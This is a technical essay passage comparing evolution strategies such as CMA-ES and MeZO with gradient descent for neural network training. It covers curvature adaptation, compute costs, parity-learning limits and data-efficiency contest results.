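Whitelam and colleagues' result also suggests a remedy. If each weight gets its own noise scale σᵢ, its effective learning rate becomes βσᵢ²/2, so stronger noise on the flat weights preconditions the search. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, sets these scales automatically, and it handles combinations of weights as well as single ones. It draws its noise from a normal distribution with a covariance matrix C, which records how strongly the noise on each pair of weights varies together. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out one round as follows:

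1. Draw N candidates θ + σy, where each step y comes from the normal distribution with covariance C. At the start C is the identity matrix, which gives every weight equal and independent noise.
2. Rank the candidates by score, keep roughly the best half, and move θ to their weighted average, with the largest weights on the best ones.
3. Update C with the steps that survived: C_new = (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c_μ(w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + w₂y₂y₂ᵀ + …) + c₁ppᵀ. Adding yyᵀ stretches the distribution along y, so similar steps become more likely. The constants c₁ and c_μ are small learning rates.
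4. Build the vector p in that formula, the evolution path, as a fading sum of the recent moves of θ. The matrix yyᵀ is the same for y and −y, so single steps can't distinguish steady progress from zigzagging. In the path, moves in the same direction add up and opposite moves cancel.
5. Adjust σ. If the recent moves add up to a longer path than random moves would, raise σ. If they add up to a shorter one, lower it.

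Long steps in a steep direction overshoot and rank badly, so mostly short ones survive, while long steps in a flat direction do no harm. C therefore shrinks in the steep directions and grows in the flat ones until the cloud of candidates matches the shape of the loss contours. On a quadratic, this happens when C is proportional to the inverse Hessian. With κ = 10,000, the noise is then 100 times as strong along the flattest direction as along the steepest. The search now proceeds as if the loss were a round bowl with κ = 1, as *The Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) explains, and Newton's method gets the same benefit.

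Natural evolution strategies reach a similar rule in a different way. They treat θ and C as the parameters of a probability distribution and adjust both to improve the average score. They measure the size of a change by how much it alters the distribution rather than the parameter values. The plain ES of Salimans and colleagues is the special case in which C is fixed. *Mirror Natural Evolution Strategies* (2019) defines an objective for which the best covariance on a quadratic is exactly the inverse Hessian, as long as the inverse Hessian lies within preset bounds.

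In 2016, Hansen could cite only intuition and strong experimental evidence that C approaches the inverse Hessian in CMA-ES itself. Akimoto (2012), in *Analysis of a Natural Gradient Algorithm on Monotonic Convex-Quadratic-Composite Functions*, had already proved this for an idealized variant that uses exact averages instead of samples. Shir and Yehudayoff, in *On the covariance-Hessian relation in evolution strategies*, proved that even when candidates are sampled with equal noise in every direction, the covariance of the best ones becomes proportional to the inverse Hessian as the population grows.

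The Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy measures curvature more directly, from opposite pairs of perturbations. In the worked update, the first pair had losses of 4.84 and 3.24. Their difference gives the slope. Their sum, minus twice the starting loss of 4, is 0.08, and dividing by σ² gives 8, the curvature term εᵀHε for that noise vector. Plain ES uses only the difference, in which the curvature term cancels. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) proves that the covariance converges to a multiple of the inverse Hessian for a version with four candidates per round. The search's speed then depends on the number of variables but not on κ. *A Superlinearly Convergent Evolution Strategy* (2025) describes the 2020 result as the first thorough proof that adapting the covariance helps. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler,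 2026) cites a 2024 proof that CMA-ES converges on quadratic losses, with the error shrinking by a constant average factor per round.

### What a full covariance costs

For a model with a billion weights, C has about 5 × 10¹⁷ distinct entries. At two bytes each, they fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, while the weights themselves fill 2 gigabytes. CMA-ES also has to factorize C to draw its candidates, and the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. Arabas, Stelmaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix*, call the factorization a significant bottleneck with only thousands of variables. Some implementations factorize C only every tenth round, which cuts this work tenfold, but a model with a billion weights would need it cut by a factor of many billions.

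Even with unlimited memory, the search would have to learn all those entries from scores. With Hansen's recommended settings, it replaces most of the old information in C over about 4d² evaluations, where d is the number of weights. For a billion weights, that is 4 × 10¹⁸ evaluations. If each evaluation used a single token of text, the search would take 8 × 10²⁷ operations. Training the same model by backpropagation on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly 70 million times fewer.

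Hansen considers these settings conservative for large d and mentions a faster rate that is slightly past the point where the method becomes unstable. At that rate, the evaluations would still take about 2,000 times as much computation as the training run. The evolution path helps most when the loss has one long flat direction. In that case, CMA-ES can learn a nearly optimal C in a number of evaluations proportional to d, which would still be on the order of a billion.

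C is hard to estimate because it has about d²/2 unknowns and each evaluation yields only one number. A gradient yields d numbers for the computation of three forward passes, which is why Adam and Muon can build their preconditioners during training.

### Cheaper covariances

The simplest way to shrink C is to keep only its diagonal, which is one noise scale per weight. A billion numbers are easy to store, but the method can then stretch its noise only along single weights, so it has the same limitation as Adam. In the earlier example of two weights that are steep only in combination, a diagonal C gives both equal noise, and κ stays at 100.

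Other versions keep a few combined directions. Arabas and colleagues describe two, MVA-ES and R1-NES, which build C from the identity matrix and a single vector. These can lengthen the noise along only one direction, so they work well when one direction dominates and poorly otherwise. Neural networks need nearly the reverse, because Ghorbani and colleagues found a few steep directions among a great many flat ones, and the noise would have to be shortened along the steep ones.

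Limited-memory methods avoid storing the full covariance matrix. One of them, LM-MA-ES, directly estimates the product of the matrix's square root and the noise. Its work per sample grows only slightly faster than the number of weights, but it may draw candidates from a different distribution than CMA-ES does.

Arabas and colleagues' own method draws from the right distribution. It keeps an archive of past successful steps and makes each new candidate from a random combination of them. They prove that with the complete history, the result is identical to CMA-ES. To save space, they keep only the most recent rounds, and they tested how many are needed on a quadratic with 30 variables and κ of a million. With 60 rounds, the method learned the curvature about as well as CMA-ES. With 10, the loss fell faster at first but then stalled, because the history was too short to represent the full range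 of curvatures. The archive is also bigger than C, the matrix it replaces. If half of each round's 120 candidates are kept, 60 rounds take up about 110,000 numbers, whereas C has 465 distinct entries. The method avoids the factorization but still has to gather and store enough information about the loss.

### When ES becomes the ordinary gradient

Real losses are not quadratic, so smoothing can change their gradients. Sarkar and colleagues proved how much, for ES with equal noise on every weight. The length of a noise vector is close to σ√d, because d small random changes add up. What matters is how this length behaves as models grow:

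| How σ changes with d | Length of the noise, σ√d | Average ES update in large models |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks faster than 1/√d | Falls to zero | The ordinary gradient |
| Shrinks in proportion to 1/√d | Stays constant | The gradient plus higher-order terms |
| Shrinks more slowly than 1/√d | Grows without limit | Can itself grow without limit |

The first row holds even for losses with jumps, if the loss is smooth near the current weights and does not grow too fast far from them. In that regime ES follows the gradient and is also affected by the Hessian's conditioning, so the theorem weakens the claim in the same paper's introduction.

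For the other two rows, Sarkar and colleagues worked out the exact update for a cubic loss. The second-order term drops out by symmetry, as it did for the quadratic, but the third-order term remains, with a size proportional to σ²d. That size stays fixed in the second regime and grows without limit in the third, except in special cases where the term cancels. More general losses can also contribute higher odd-order terms.

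The theorem describes a sequence of ever larger models and an average over infinitely many copies, so we cannot use it to assign a particular training run to one of the rows. Dailey and colleagues used σ = 0.001 on about 7 billion weights, which gives a noise length of about 84, far from zero. But the theorem also assumes that the length of the weight vector does not grow with d, and in real models it may grow.

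The third-order term acts as a penalty on total curvature. When the loss is not quadratic, tr(H) varies from place to place, so ES lowers the loss plus (σ²/2) tr(H), which pushes it towards regions where the total curvature is small. This fits a 2018 analysis by Joel Lehman and others, which, according to Dailey and colleagues, found that ES estimates a gradient but favors robust solutions. Flatter regions can permit a higher learning rate, but the penalty does not make the curvatures more equal, and κ depends on their ratio.

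### What stronger noise can do on a rough loss

Smoothing does remove steep curvature that comes from fine-scale roughness. The Rastrigin function, a standard test problem, is a bowl covered with ripples, in which each weight w contributes w² − 10 cos(2πw) plus a constant. The bowl has a curvature of 2, and the ripples add up to 395 more. A gradient method near a minimum must therefore keep its learning rate below about 0.005, and it usually settles in the nearest dip.

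Averaging over noise leaves the bowl's curvature at 2 and multiplies the ripples by e^(−2π²σ²). With σ = 0.01, this factor is 0.998, so the ripples barely shrink. In Gissler's experiments, an ES with this σ that started close to a local minimum of this function converged to that minimum. With σ = 0.6, the factor is about 0.0008, so the curvature lies between 1.7 and 2.3 everywhere, the false minima disappear, and a learning rate of 0.8 is safe. A larger σ also makes jumps in the score more gradual.

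The claim that ES mitigates ill-conditioned curvature therefore holds for narrow ripples but not for broad valleys. The slowdown from rare words comes from broad valleys, at least in the quadratic model of it, where the curvatures are the same at every point and smoothing cannot change them.

Fine-tuning rewards have fine-scale roughness. When Dailey and colleagues moved a language model along a random direction, its accuracy jumped up and down over distances much smaller than the noise scale σ, even though its answers were deterministic. On the Sudoku task, compared with σ at 0.001, setting σ to 0.0001 or 0.00025 produced more copies that beat the unperturbed model, but training made much less progress. These small perturbations changed the true score by less than the roughness did, so the ranking of the copies was mostly accidental. Very large perturbations also did worse, because differences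 in curvature between directions outweighed differences in slope.

Dailey and colleagues derive the best compromise for a quadratic loss with random roughness of typical size s:

σ_best = (2s² / tr(H²))^(1/4)

Here tr(H²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so it depends mostly on the largest ones. A few very steep directions can therefore force σ to be small in all the others, much as they limit the learning rate in gradient descent.

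## What else is search supposed to offer that gradients do not?

Conditioning gives little reason to prefer search, but supporters of search make four other arguments. They say search can train networks that have no useful gradient and can explore many solutions instead of settling on one. They also say it might find solutions that gradient descent misses, and could turn spare computing power into better models when training text runs short. Search does have an advantage where no gradient exists, though gradient methods have workarounds for many of these cases. In the main experiments behind the other three arguments, either gradient descent recovers after a simple change or gradients still train the networks.

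### Networks and rewards without a useful gradient

Backpropagation needs a nonzero slope at every step from the weights to the loss, but rounding is flat except where it jumps. Suppose a network rounds a weight to the nearest whole number before using it, and the loss is 1 if the rounded weight is 0, and 0 if it is 1. At a weight of 0.3, the loss is 1 and a small change to the weight leaves it at 1, so the slope is zero and gradient descent never changes the weight.

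ES can move because it averages over noise. With σ = 0.1, about 2% of copies land above 0.5 and score better, so the smoothed loss has a slope of −0.54. With σ = 0.02, the jump is ten standard deviations away and almost no copies reach it. So search can cross a flat region only if its noise is wide enough for some copies to reach the other side.

A symbolic module inside a network, such as a calculator or a database query, causes the same difficulty, as does a task that gives a single score for a whole answer. A search method needs only the final score in all these cases. In *Dust*, a paper from the research laboratory Q Labs, Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026) add that architectures, optimizers and chips have all developed around backpropagation. They think the need for gradients may be excluding designs that would work well with more computing power.

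Developers already have ways to work around missing gradients. To train integer weights, they can keep a real-valued copy of each weight, round it in the forward pass, and treat the rounding as having a slope of 1 in the backward pass. If the loss in the example is one minus the rounded weight, this gives a slope of −1, so gradient descent correctly increases the weight. But the slope is not real, and the errors can add up in a deep network.

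Developers can train a language model with gradients even when the reward depends only on the outcome, because the model outputs probabilities. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward, and the probabilities have gradients even if the reward does not. GRPO, a method widely used to fine-tune language models, samples several answers to a question, scores them, and uses gradients to make the answers that beat the group's average more likely. These gradients are noisy because they depend on which answers the model happened to produce.

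Some problems that lack a useful gradient can be solved without population-based search. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studies networks whose units have flat regions, where the gradient vanishes, and shows that a different update rule can solve the learning problem efficiently while still using only local information. Search is most useful where no such substitute for the gradient exists or where the substitutes are too inaccurate. Sarkar and colleagues have tested it on one demanding case, pretraining a language model with integer weights.

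### Does gradient descent settle in the wrong place?

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and some of those fits work badly on new data. Gradient descent follows one path and ends at a single fit.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that a bad starting point can lead stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to weights that fit the training images but do poorly on new ones. Using four image-classifier designs and four datasets, they made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels, and gave every copy a random label. They trained each network to memorize these labels, then trained it on the correct ones. Plain SGD still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower than from a random start. The distance from the bad start to the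 final weights was typically only about 0.2 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with about 0.9 from a random start.

Standard training techniques repaired the damage. These are the results for one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Training method | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy after memorizing random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
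| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Dahal and colleagues cite this work as evidence that gradient methods explore the loss poorly. It is weak evidence for search. Developers normally start from random weights, and even from a deliberately bad start, gradient training with the usual techniques reached a good solution. Scoring a population on the training images would also do little to move it away from the bad solution, since the good and bad solutions both classify every training image correctly. To benefit from exploration, a method needs some way to identify which solutions will generalize, such as a held-out dataset or a preference for simpler networks.

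Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, agree that the space of weights is too large to search directly, so they searched the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. For each training image, they looked for activations that would lead an untrained network to the correct label. They then trained a network by gradient descent to produce those activations.

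Their network had three blocks of layers, whose outputs contained 57,600, 12,544 and 2,304 numbers. The search on the CIFAR images worked as follows:

1. Make 240 noisy versions of the input, run the network on each, and record the first block's output.
2. Keep the 20 outputs that lead to the lowest loss on the correct label. Create 220 children by averaging pairs of parents and adding noise, with stronger noise for 100 of them. Blur and rescale the children, then run the remaining layers to score them.
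3. Repeat for 300 generations and fix the best output. Then search the second and third blocks for 100 generations each, and the final class scores for 10.
4. Store the results, and train a network with three times as many layers per block to reproduce them. Only its final classification layer learns from the searched class scores.

The blurring turned out to be crucial, because without it gradient descent had trouble learning the activations. The resulting networks came close to ordinary SGD but did not beat it:

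| Dataset | Ordinary SGD | Trained on searched activations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with cropped and flipped images | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100 with cropped and flipped images | 71.8% | 69.2% |

In the last two rows, the first block had no searched targets of its own. When it did, accuracy fell to 90.6% and 66.5%.

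The search did find different solutions, with activations nearly perpendicular to those of networks trained with SGD, and additional runs kept finding new ones. But Vegesna and Dahal did not show that choosing among these solutions improves accuracy, and they leave open how far diverse activations lead to diverse networks. The search also used the label of every image, so it only had to find activations that gave a known answer, whereas gradient descent had the harder task of learning weights that work on new images.

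The search also took a lot of computation. It tried about 112,000 children per image, each requiring a run through part of the network, whereas the gradient training that followed took 90 passes through the dataset. Accuracy rose with larger populations and more generations, but only up to a point.

### Solutions that networks can represent but do not learn

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built a network by hand that solves a class of logic puzzles perfectly, then found that training did not produce an equivalent one. Each puzzle lists some facts and if-then rules and asks whether another fact follows. They used a 12-layer version of BERT, an early language model from Google. In the hand-built network, the first layer reads the puzzle and each later layer applies the rules once. This network solved every puzzle needing up to ten steps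 of reasoning.

They then trained the same architecture on puzzles needing up to six steps, which they generated in two ways. The "rule-first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The "label-first" method decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that agree. Each set had 560,000 puzzles, divided between training and testing. Networks tested on the kind of puzzle they had trained on scored at least 95.5%, however many steps the puzzle needed. On the other kind, the network trained on rule-first puzzles fell to 57.3% at six steps, and the one trained on label-first puzzles fell to 53.0% at only two. Training on both kinds didn't solve the problem, because the resulting network scored 55.2% on six-step puzzles generated by a slightly changed label-first method.

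The trained networks had learned statistical shortcuts. For example, adding rules can only increase the number of statements that follow from them, so a puzzle with many rules is more likely to have the answer "true". In the rule-first set, "true" was the more common answer among puzzles with more than 40 rules.

Selection on the same puzzles would also favor the shortcuts, because they earn high scores whatever the training method. The hand-built weights would score 4.5 points higher than the trained ones on the hardest rule-first puzzles, so selection would keep them if a member of the population ever had them, but reaching them would be difficult. A search could progress gradually only if partly correct reasoning scored better than the shortcuts, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also used a small model, BERT, and much larger models trained with gradients now reason far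 better.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a cleaner example. A network is given a string of k random bits and has to say whether the number of 1s in a secretly chosen set of positions is odd or even, a function known as a parity. A network with one hidden layer of 10 × k units can represent any parity. But training became harder as k grew, and at around k = 30 the network still did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

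This is because the gradient hardly depends on the secret. There are 2^k possible parities of k bits, and any two are uncorrelated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, at any fixed setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across the possible secrets is at most G²/2^k, where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 bits, the gradient typically varies by no more than G/32,768. The result holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help.

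One might hope that a population would do better by trying weights far from the current ones. A short calculation shows that it does not. Suppose each network answers +1 or −1, and let c be the correlation between its answers and the correct ones, so that its accuracy is (1 + c)/2. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of one network's correlations with all 2^k of them add up to 1. This has two consequences:

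- The typical correlation with a random parity is 1/√(2^k), or 1/32,768 for 30 bits. Distinguishing such a small correlation from chance takes about a billion examples for each copy.
- An accuracy of 55% requires c = 0.1, and a network can reach that on at most 100 of the roughly 1.07 billion parities. A blind search would have to try at least 10 million networks before it could expect one that good. With 100 bits, it would have to try more than 10²⁸.

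The loss is therefore almost flat except very close to an answer, and no choice of σ helps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point to an older result that no algorithm can learn parities if it gets information about the data only through approximate averages. This result also applies to an ES or a genetic algorithm that scores each copy by its average loss.

Individual examples contain far more information than the averages do. Each labeled string gives one equation about which positions count, and slightly more than k strings are usually enough to solve for all of them with ordinary algebra. Gradient descent can use this information too. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD can learn parities in a reasonable number of steps if it uses small enough batches and starts from carefully constructed weights, which do not depend on the secret. Parities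 are hard here because of averaging, which remains when search replaces gradients with averaged scores.

Feedback on the parts of a problem helps much more. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several images of sloping lines and asked for the parity of their directions. Training on the final answer alone was slow and made no progress when there were many images. Adding a label for each line let the network learn much faster. Selection also depends on partial credit. Finding the right combination of 30 on-off settings takes about half a billion guesses on average if the score changes only when all of them are right, but 30 trials if each correct setting raises the score and the settings are flipped one at a time.

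A population therefore does better than a gradient when the loss is flat at the current weights but lower at nearby weights that the noise can reach, as in the rounding example. It has no such advantage when the loss is flat almost everywhere.

### When computing power outgrows text

Dahal and colleagues base their broadest case for search on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Dahal and colleagues regard differentiability as a built-in human assumption that helps when computing power is scarce and gets in the way when it is plentiful. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing itself and overtook a version that had started from human games. But AlphaGo Zero searched over moves, not network weights, which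 it trained by gradient descent. Its success supports using more computation and less human data, but is little evidence on whether to replace gradients.

Text may well become a tighter limit than computing power. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computing power spent on pretraining quadruples. Extra computation would then have to be used to learn more from the same text.

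Q Labs set up a contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), to encourage this. Every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The main track has almost no limit on computation, and Q Labs' rules list evolutionary search among the methods the contest makes practical. In March 2026 Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency, meaning that an entry trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion.

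Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, publish the reference losses behind this measure, for standard models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. Applying them to the contest's records shows where the gain came from:

| Record in the unlimited track | Loss | Data efficiency | Hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with strong regularization (February 26) | 3.402 | 3.9× | 0.8 |
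| Eight such models, averaged (February 27) | 3.264 | 5.2× | 6.7 |
| Better architecture, longer training, each model also learning from the previous one (March 7) | 3.126 | 8.0× | 16 |
| Larger models that reuse some layers, better settings (March 19) | 3.045 | 10.1× | 88 |
| More models and further refinements (April 23) | 3.001 | 12.1× | 272 |

All of these models were trained with gradients, and the list of records up to early May 2026 contains no evolutionary method. A single model can also be very data-efficient. By late April, the best entry in the one-hour track had a loss of 3.195, equivalent to 6.1 times the data efficiency of a standard model.

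Kim and colleagues measured the effects of regularization and ensembles separately, using 200 million tokens and a different baseline. Their standard models began to overfit when they were too large or saw the text too many times. Raising weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, to about 30 times its usual strength let larger models keep improving. They estimate that data efficiency approaches 2.29 times the baseline's as these models grow, and 5.17 times when many of them are averaged. These limits are extrapolations, but the models they trained came fairly close. One model with 1.4 billion weights reached 2.09 times, and an ensemble of five reached 3.75 times.

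An ensemble takes more computation to use because every member has to process the text. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by training one model of 300 million weights to imitate an ensemble of eight models of the same size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model.

Mandal and colleagues found a way to build the ensemble with less training. Their method, q0, trains a few models and repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, saving a copy at each low point. Each new copy learns from the text and from the predictions of the copy before it. The method then uses about 132,000 held-out tokens to decide how much each copy's predictions should count. It matched an ensemble of eight separately trained models with 56 passes through the text instead of 256, and a longer run reached 12.9 times the standard data efficiency. q0 also adds random noise to the saved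 copies' weights at the start of each new cycle, but it does not score the noisy versions and keep the best, so it is not evolutionary search.

In an ensemble limited to eight copies, the weighting fitted to the held-out tokens included only two of the eight copies that scored best individually. The other six scored worse on their own but corrected mistakes that the rest made. A genetic algorithm that kept only the top scorers would have discarded those six.

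The Slowrun results support the idea that a population of models can learn more from scarce text. They don't show that search should choose the weights, because gradient descent trained every member. Showing that would require a zeroth-order method to beat these ensembles with similar compute.

### Combining selection with gradients

Some methods train the weights with gradients and use selection for the choices that gradients handle poorly. In population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and others introduced in 2017, many networks train in parallel with different learning rates and other settings. At intervals, a poorly performing network copies the weights and settings of a better one, changes the settings slightly, and continues training. The settings can therefore adapt during training instead of staying fixed from the start.

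The computation grows in proportion to the number of networks in the population, but some of it replaces the separate trial runs that developers would otherwise use to find good settings, so the net increase is smaller.

Evolutionary SGD also recombines and mutates the weights themselves. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Stochastic Gradient Descent for Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, describe each generation as follows:

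1. Give every network an optimizer, such as SGD or Adam, with randomly chosen settings, and train it with gradients. If a pass through the data makes a network worse, undo that pass.
2. Create new networks by averaging the weights of several parents, favoring the better ones, and adding noise.
3. Rank parents and children together. Fill 60% of the next population with the best and the rest with a random choice from the others, to keep it diverse.

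The best network never gets worse on the data used for ranking, because the method undoes harmful training and always keeps the top scorer. This does not guarantee better results on new data.

In the speech-recognition experiments, the population had 100 networks and each generation produced 400 children. Cui and colleagues compared the method with one well-tuned network and with the best of an equally large population that trained without any exchange. Lower numbers are better in all four rows:

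| Task and measure | One network | Best of a separate population | Evolutionary SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news, word errors | 17.4% | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Telephone speech, word errors | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, classification errors | 8.34% | 8.24% | 7.52% |
| Penn Treebank text, perplexity | 64.58 | 63.96 | 63.73 |

The gain in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, was small, and most of it came from training a population instead of a single network. On the other three tasks, most of the gain came from evolution. When Cui and colleagues removed only the evolution step, the results fell to about the level of the single network.

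Early in training, almost all the children were worse than their parents, but more of them survived in later generations. This is probably because averaging weights works only when the parents have settled in the same region of the loss landscape. Mandal and colleagues mention this requirement for weight averaging in general, and their method averages predictions instead of weights when models come from different starting points.

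Most of the computation in evolutionary SGD goes into the gradient steps, since scoring the children needs only forward passes. With one chip per network, a run takes about as long as ordinary training, but a population of 100 uses about 100 times as much computation. At the end, the method keeps only the best of the 100 networks. Cui and colleagues did not compare the method with an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, which would take about as much computation to train.

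## Why does search need more evaluations as networks grow?

An evolution strategy (ES) measures the slope of the loss along random directions, and in a space with a billion dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The number of evaluations needed for an accurate gradient estimate therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights, d. Training can need far fewer evaluations when the loss curves appreciably in only a few directions, which seems to happen in fine-tuning. The number of guesses needed in blind guessing depends instead on how common good weight settings are.

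### The noise in an estimated gradient

Suppose the loss is linear, with gradient g, over the range of the noise. Then the slope along a noise vector ε is gᵀε, and the ES estimate is the average of N noise vectors, each multiplied by its slope.

Over many repetitions the estimate averages out to g, but any single estimate is usually much longer than g. To see why, take one noise vector and rotate the axes so that g lies along the first. If the vector's entries are z₁ to z_d, its slope is |g|z₁, and the slope times the vector has a squared length of

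|g|² z₁² (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²)

For standard normal numbers, z₁⁴ averages 3, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1. The total averages (d + 2)|g|². The true gradient accounts for |g|² of this, and the remaining (d + 1)|g|² is random error. Averaging N independent vectors divides the error by N:

expected squared length = |g|² × (1 + (d + 1)/N)

The part of the estimate that points along g has an average length of |g|. Dividing it by the length of the whole estimate gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is about √(N/(N + d + 1)). A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment, and 0 means that the two are perpendicular. For a network with a billion weights:

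| Noise vectors per update | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 0.03 |
| 333 million | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.71 |
| 4.3 billion | 0.9 |

Each vector needs one evaluation if the search subtracts the starting loss, or two if it uses opposite pairs. A gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take at least as much arithmetic as computing 110 million exact gradients on the same data.

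A poor estimate also forces the search to take smaller steps. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the best update with N vectors in a network of d weights lowers the loss by N/(N + d + 1) as much as the best gradient step. Matching one gradient step then takes (N + d + 1)/N updates of N vectors each, or N + d + 1 vectors in total. For a billion weights, that is about a billion vectors, whether the search uses one per update or a million. Using more vectors per update mainly reduces the number of updates that must run in sequence.

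### What a backward pass supplies

Each score gives the search one equation, gᵀε = slope, for the d unknown components of the gradient g. Cleverer processing of the scores helps only a little. With N slopes and no other information about g, the best guess is the part of g that lies in the space spanned by the noise vectors ε, and its cosine with g is typically √(N/d). Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would still take d/4 evaluations, or 250 million for a network with a billion weights.

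Backpropagation avoids this limit by using the network's internal signals. For a single token, a weight's slope is the signal entering that weight multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the output the weight feeds. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but two lists of 4,096 numbers determine all their slopes. The forward pass computes the list of input signals, and the backward pass computes the list of output slopes. A search that uses only the final score has neither list, although node perturbation exploits part of this structure by adding noise to the outputs instead of the far more numerous weights.

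### Bounds on the worst case

In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), later expanded with Vladimir Spokoiny, Nesterov proved that random search of this kind usually needs at most d times as many steps as gradient descent. The result covers convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. The proof relies on bounding the squared length of a one-vector estimate by (d + 4)|g|², which is close to the exact value of (d + 2)|g|² above. Adding momentum makes the search converge faster, as it does for gradient descent.

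Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, showed that for some convex problems no method can avoid the dependence on d. They studied methods that draw a random data example at each step and may evaluate the loss on it for more than one setting of the weights. To bring the loss within a distance δ of its minimum, the number of steps needed grows as follows:

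| Information at each step | Steps needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| The full gradient | 1/δ² |
| Two evaluations on the same example | d/δ² |
| One evaluation | d²/δ² |

With m evaluations per step, d/δ² falls to about d/(mδ²), and d evaluations per step recover the speed of the full gradient. The second evaluation helps so much because examples vary in difficulty, and subtracting one score from another on the same example removes that variation. Qiu and colleagues, in the paper on fine-tuning with 30 copies, cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and others, which also found that the number of evaluations needed for this kind of exploration grows quadratically with the number of parameters.

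The lower bound comes from a deliberately simple problem in which the loss is linear and the best setting depends on d hidden plus and minus signs. A method has to get most of the signs right, but each evaluation returns a single number that mixes all of them with noise. Duchi and colleagues note that if one evaluation took as much computation as one entry of the gradient, search and gradient descent would need the same amount of computation overall. But backpropagation computes each entry with far less computation than an evaluation takes.

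Nesterov also writes that since the early 1980s, programs have been able to compute a whole gradient with at most four times the work of evaluating the function, which removed most of the reason to do without gradients. One exception Nesterov lists is that backpropagation must store its intermediate results, which may not fit in memory.

### MeZO: two evaluations per step

Memory was the reason that Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, tried search on language models. Their method, MeZO, repeats these steps:

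1. Pick a batch of examples and a random seed. Generate the noise from the seed, add it to the weights and record the loss.
2. Regenerate the same noise, subtract it twice and record the loss on the same batch.
3. Add the noise once more to restore the original weights.
4. Divide the difference between the losses by 2σ to get the slope, and move the weights along the noise vector by minus the learning rate times the slope.

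MeZO never stores the noise, so it needs about as much memory as running the model. Fine-tuning with Adam also requires storing the signals inside the network, the gradient, and Adam's two running averages. For a 13-billion-weight model from Meta's OPT family, Adam took 316 gigabytes and MeZO took 26. On one 80-gigabyte GPU, MeZO could fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights, while Adam could handle only 2.7 billion. Anyone with the original model can rebuild the fine-tuned one from the first seed and the recorded slopes. For 20,000 steps on a 66-billion-weight model, the seed and slopes take up less than 0.1 megabytes.

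On OPT-13B, with 1,000 training examples per task, the best of three versions of MeZO matched Adam to within one point, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. On the other four it trailed by 3 to 14 points. Five of the tasks show the range:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Best MeZO version | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
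| ReCoRD (filling in a missing name) | 81.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| MultiRC (judging answers about a passage) | 46.9 | 63.7 | 71.1 |
| CB (does one statement follow from another?) | 46.4 | 69.6 | 83.9 |

MeZO took 20,000 steps on these tasks and Adam took 625. MeZO also used larger batches, so it did roughly 43 times as much arithmetic, counting a gradient as three forward passes. On RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million weights, MeZO ran for 100,000 steps and Adam for 1,000.

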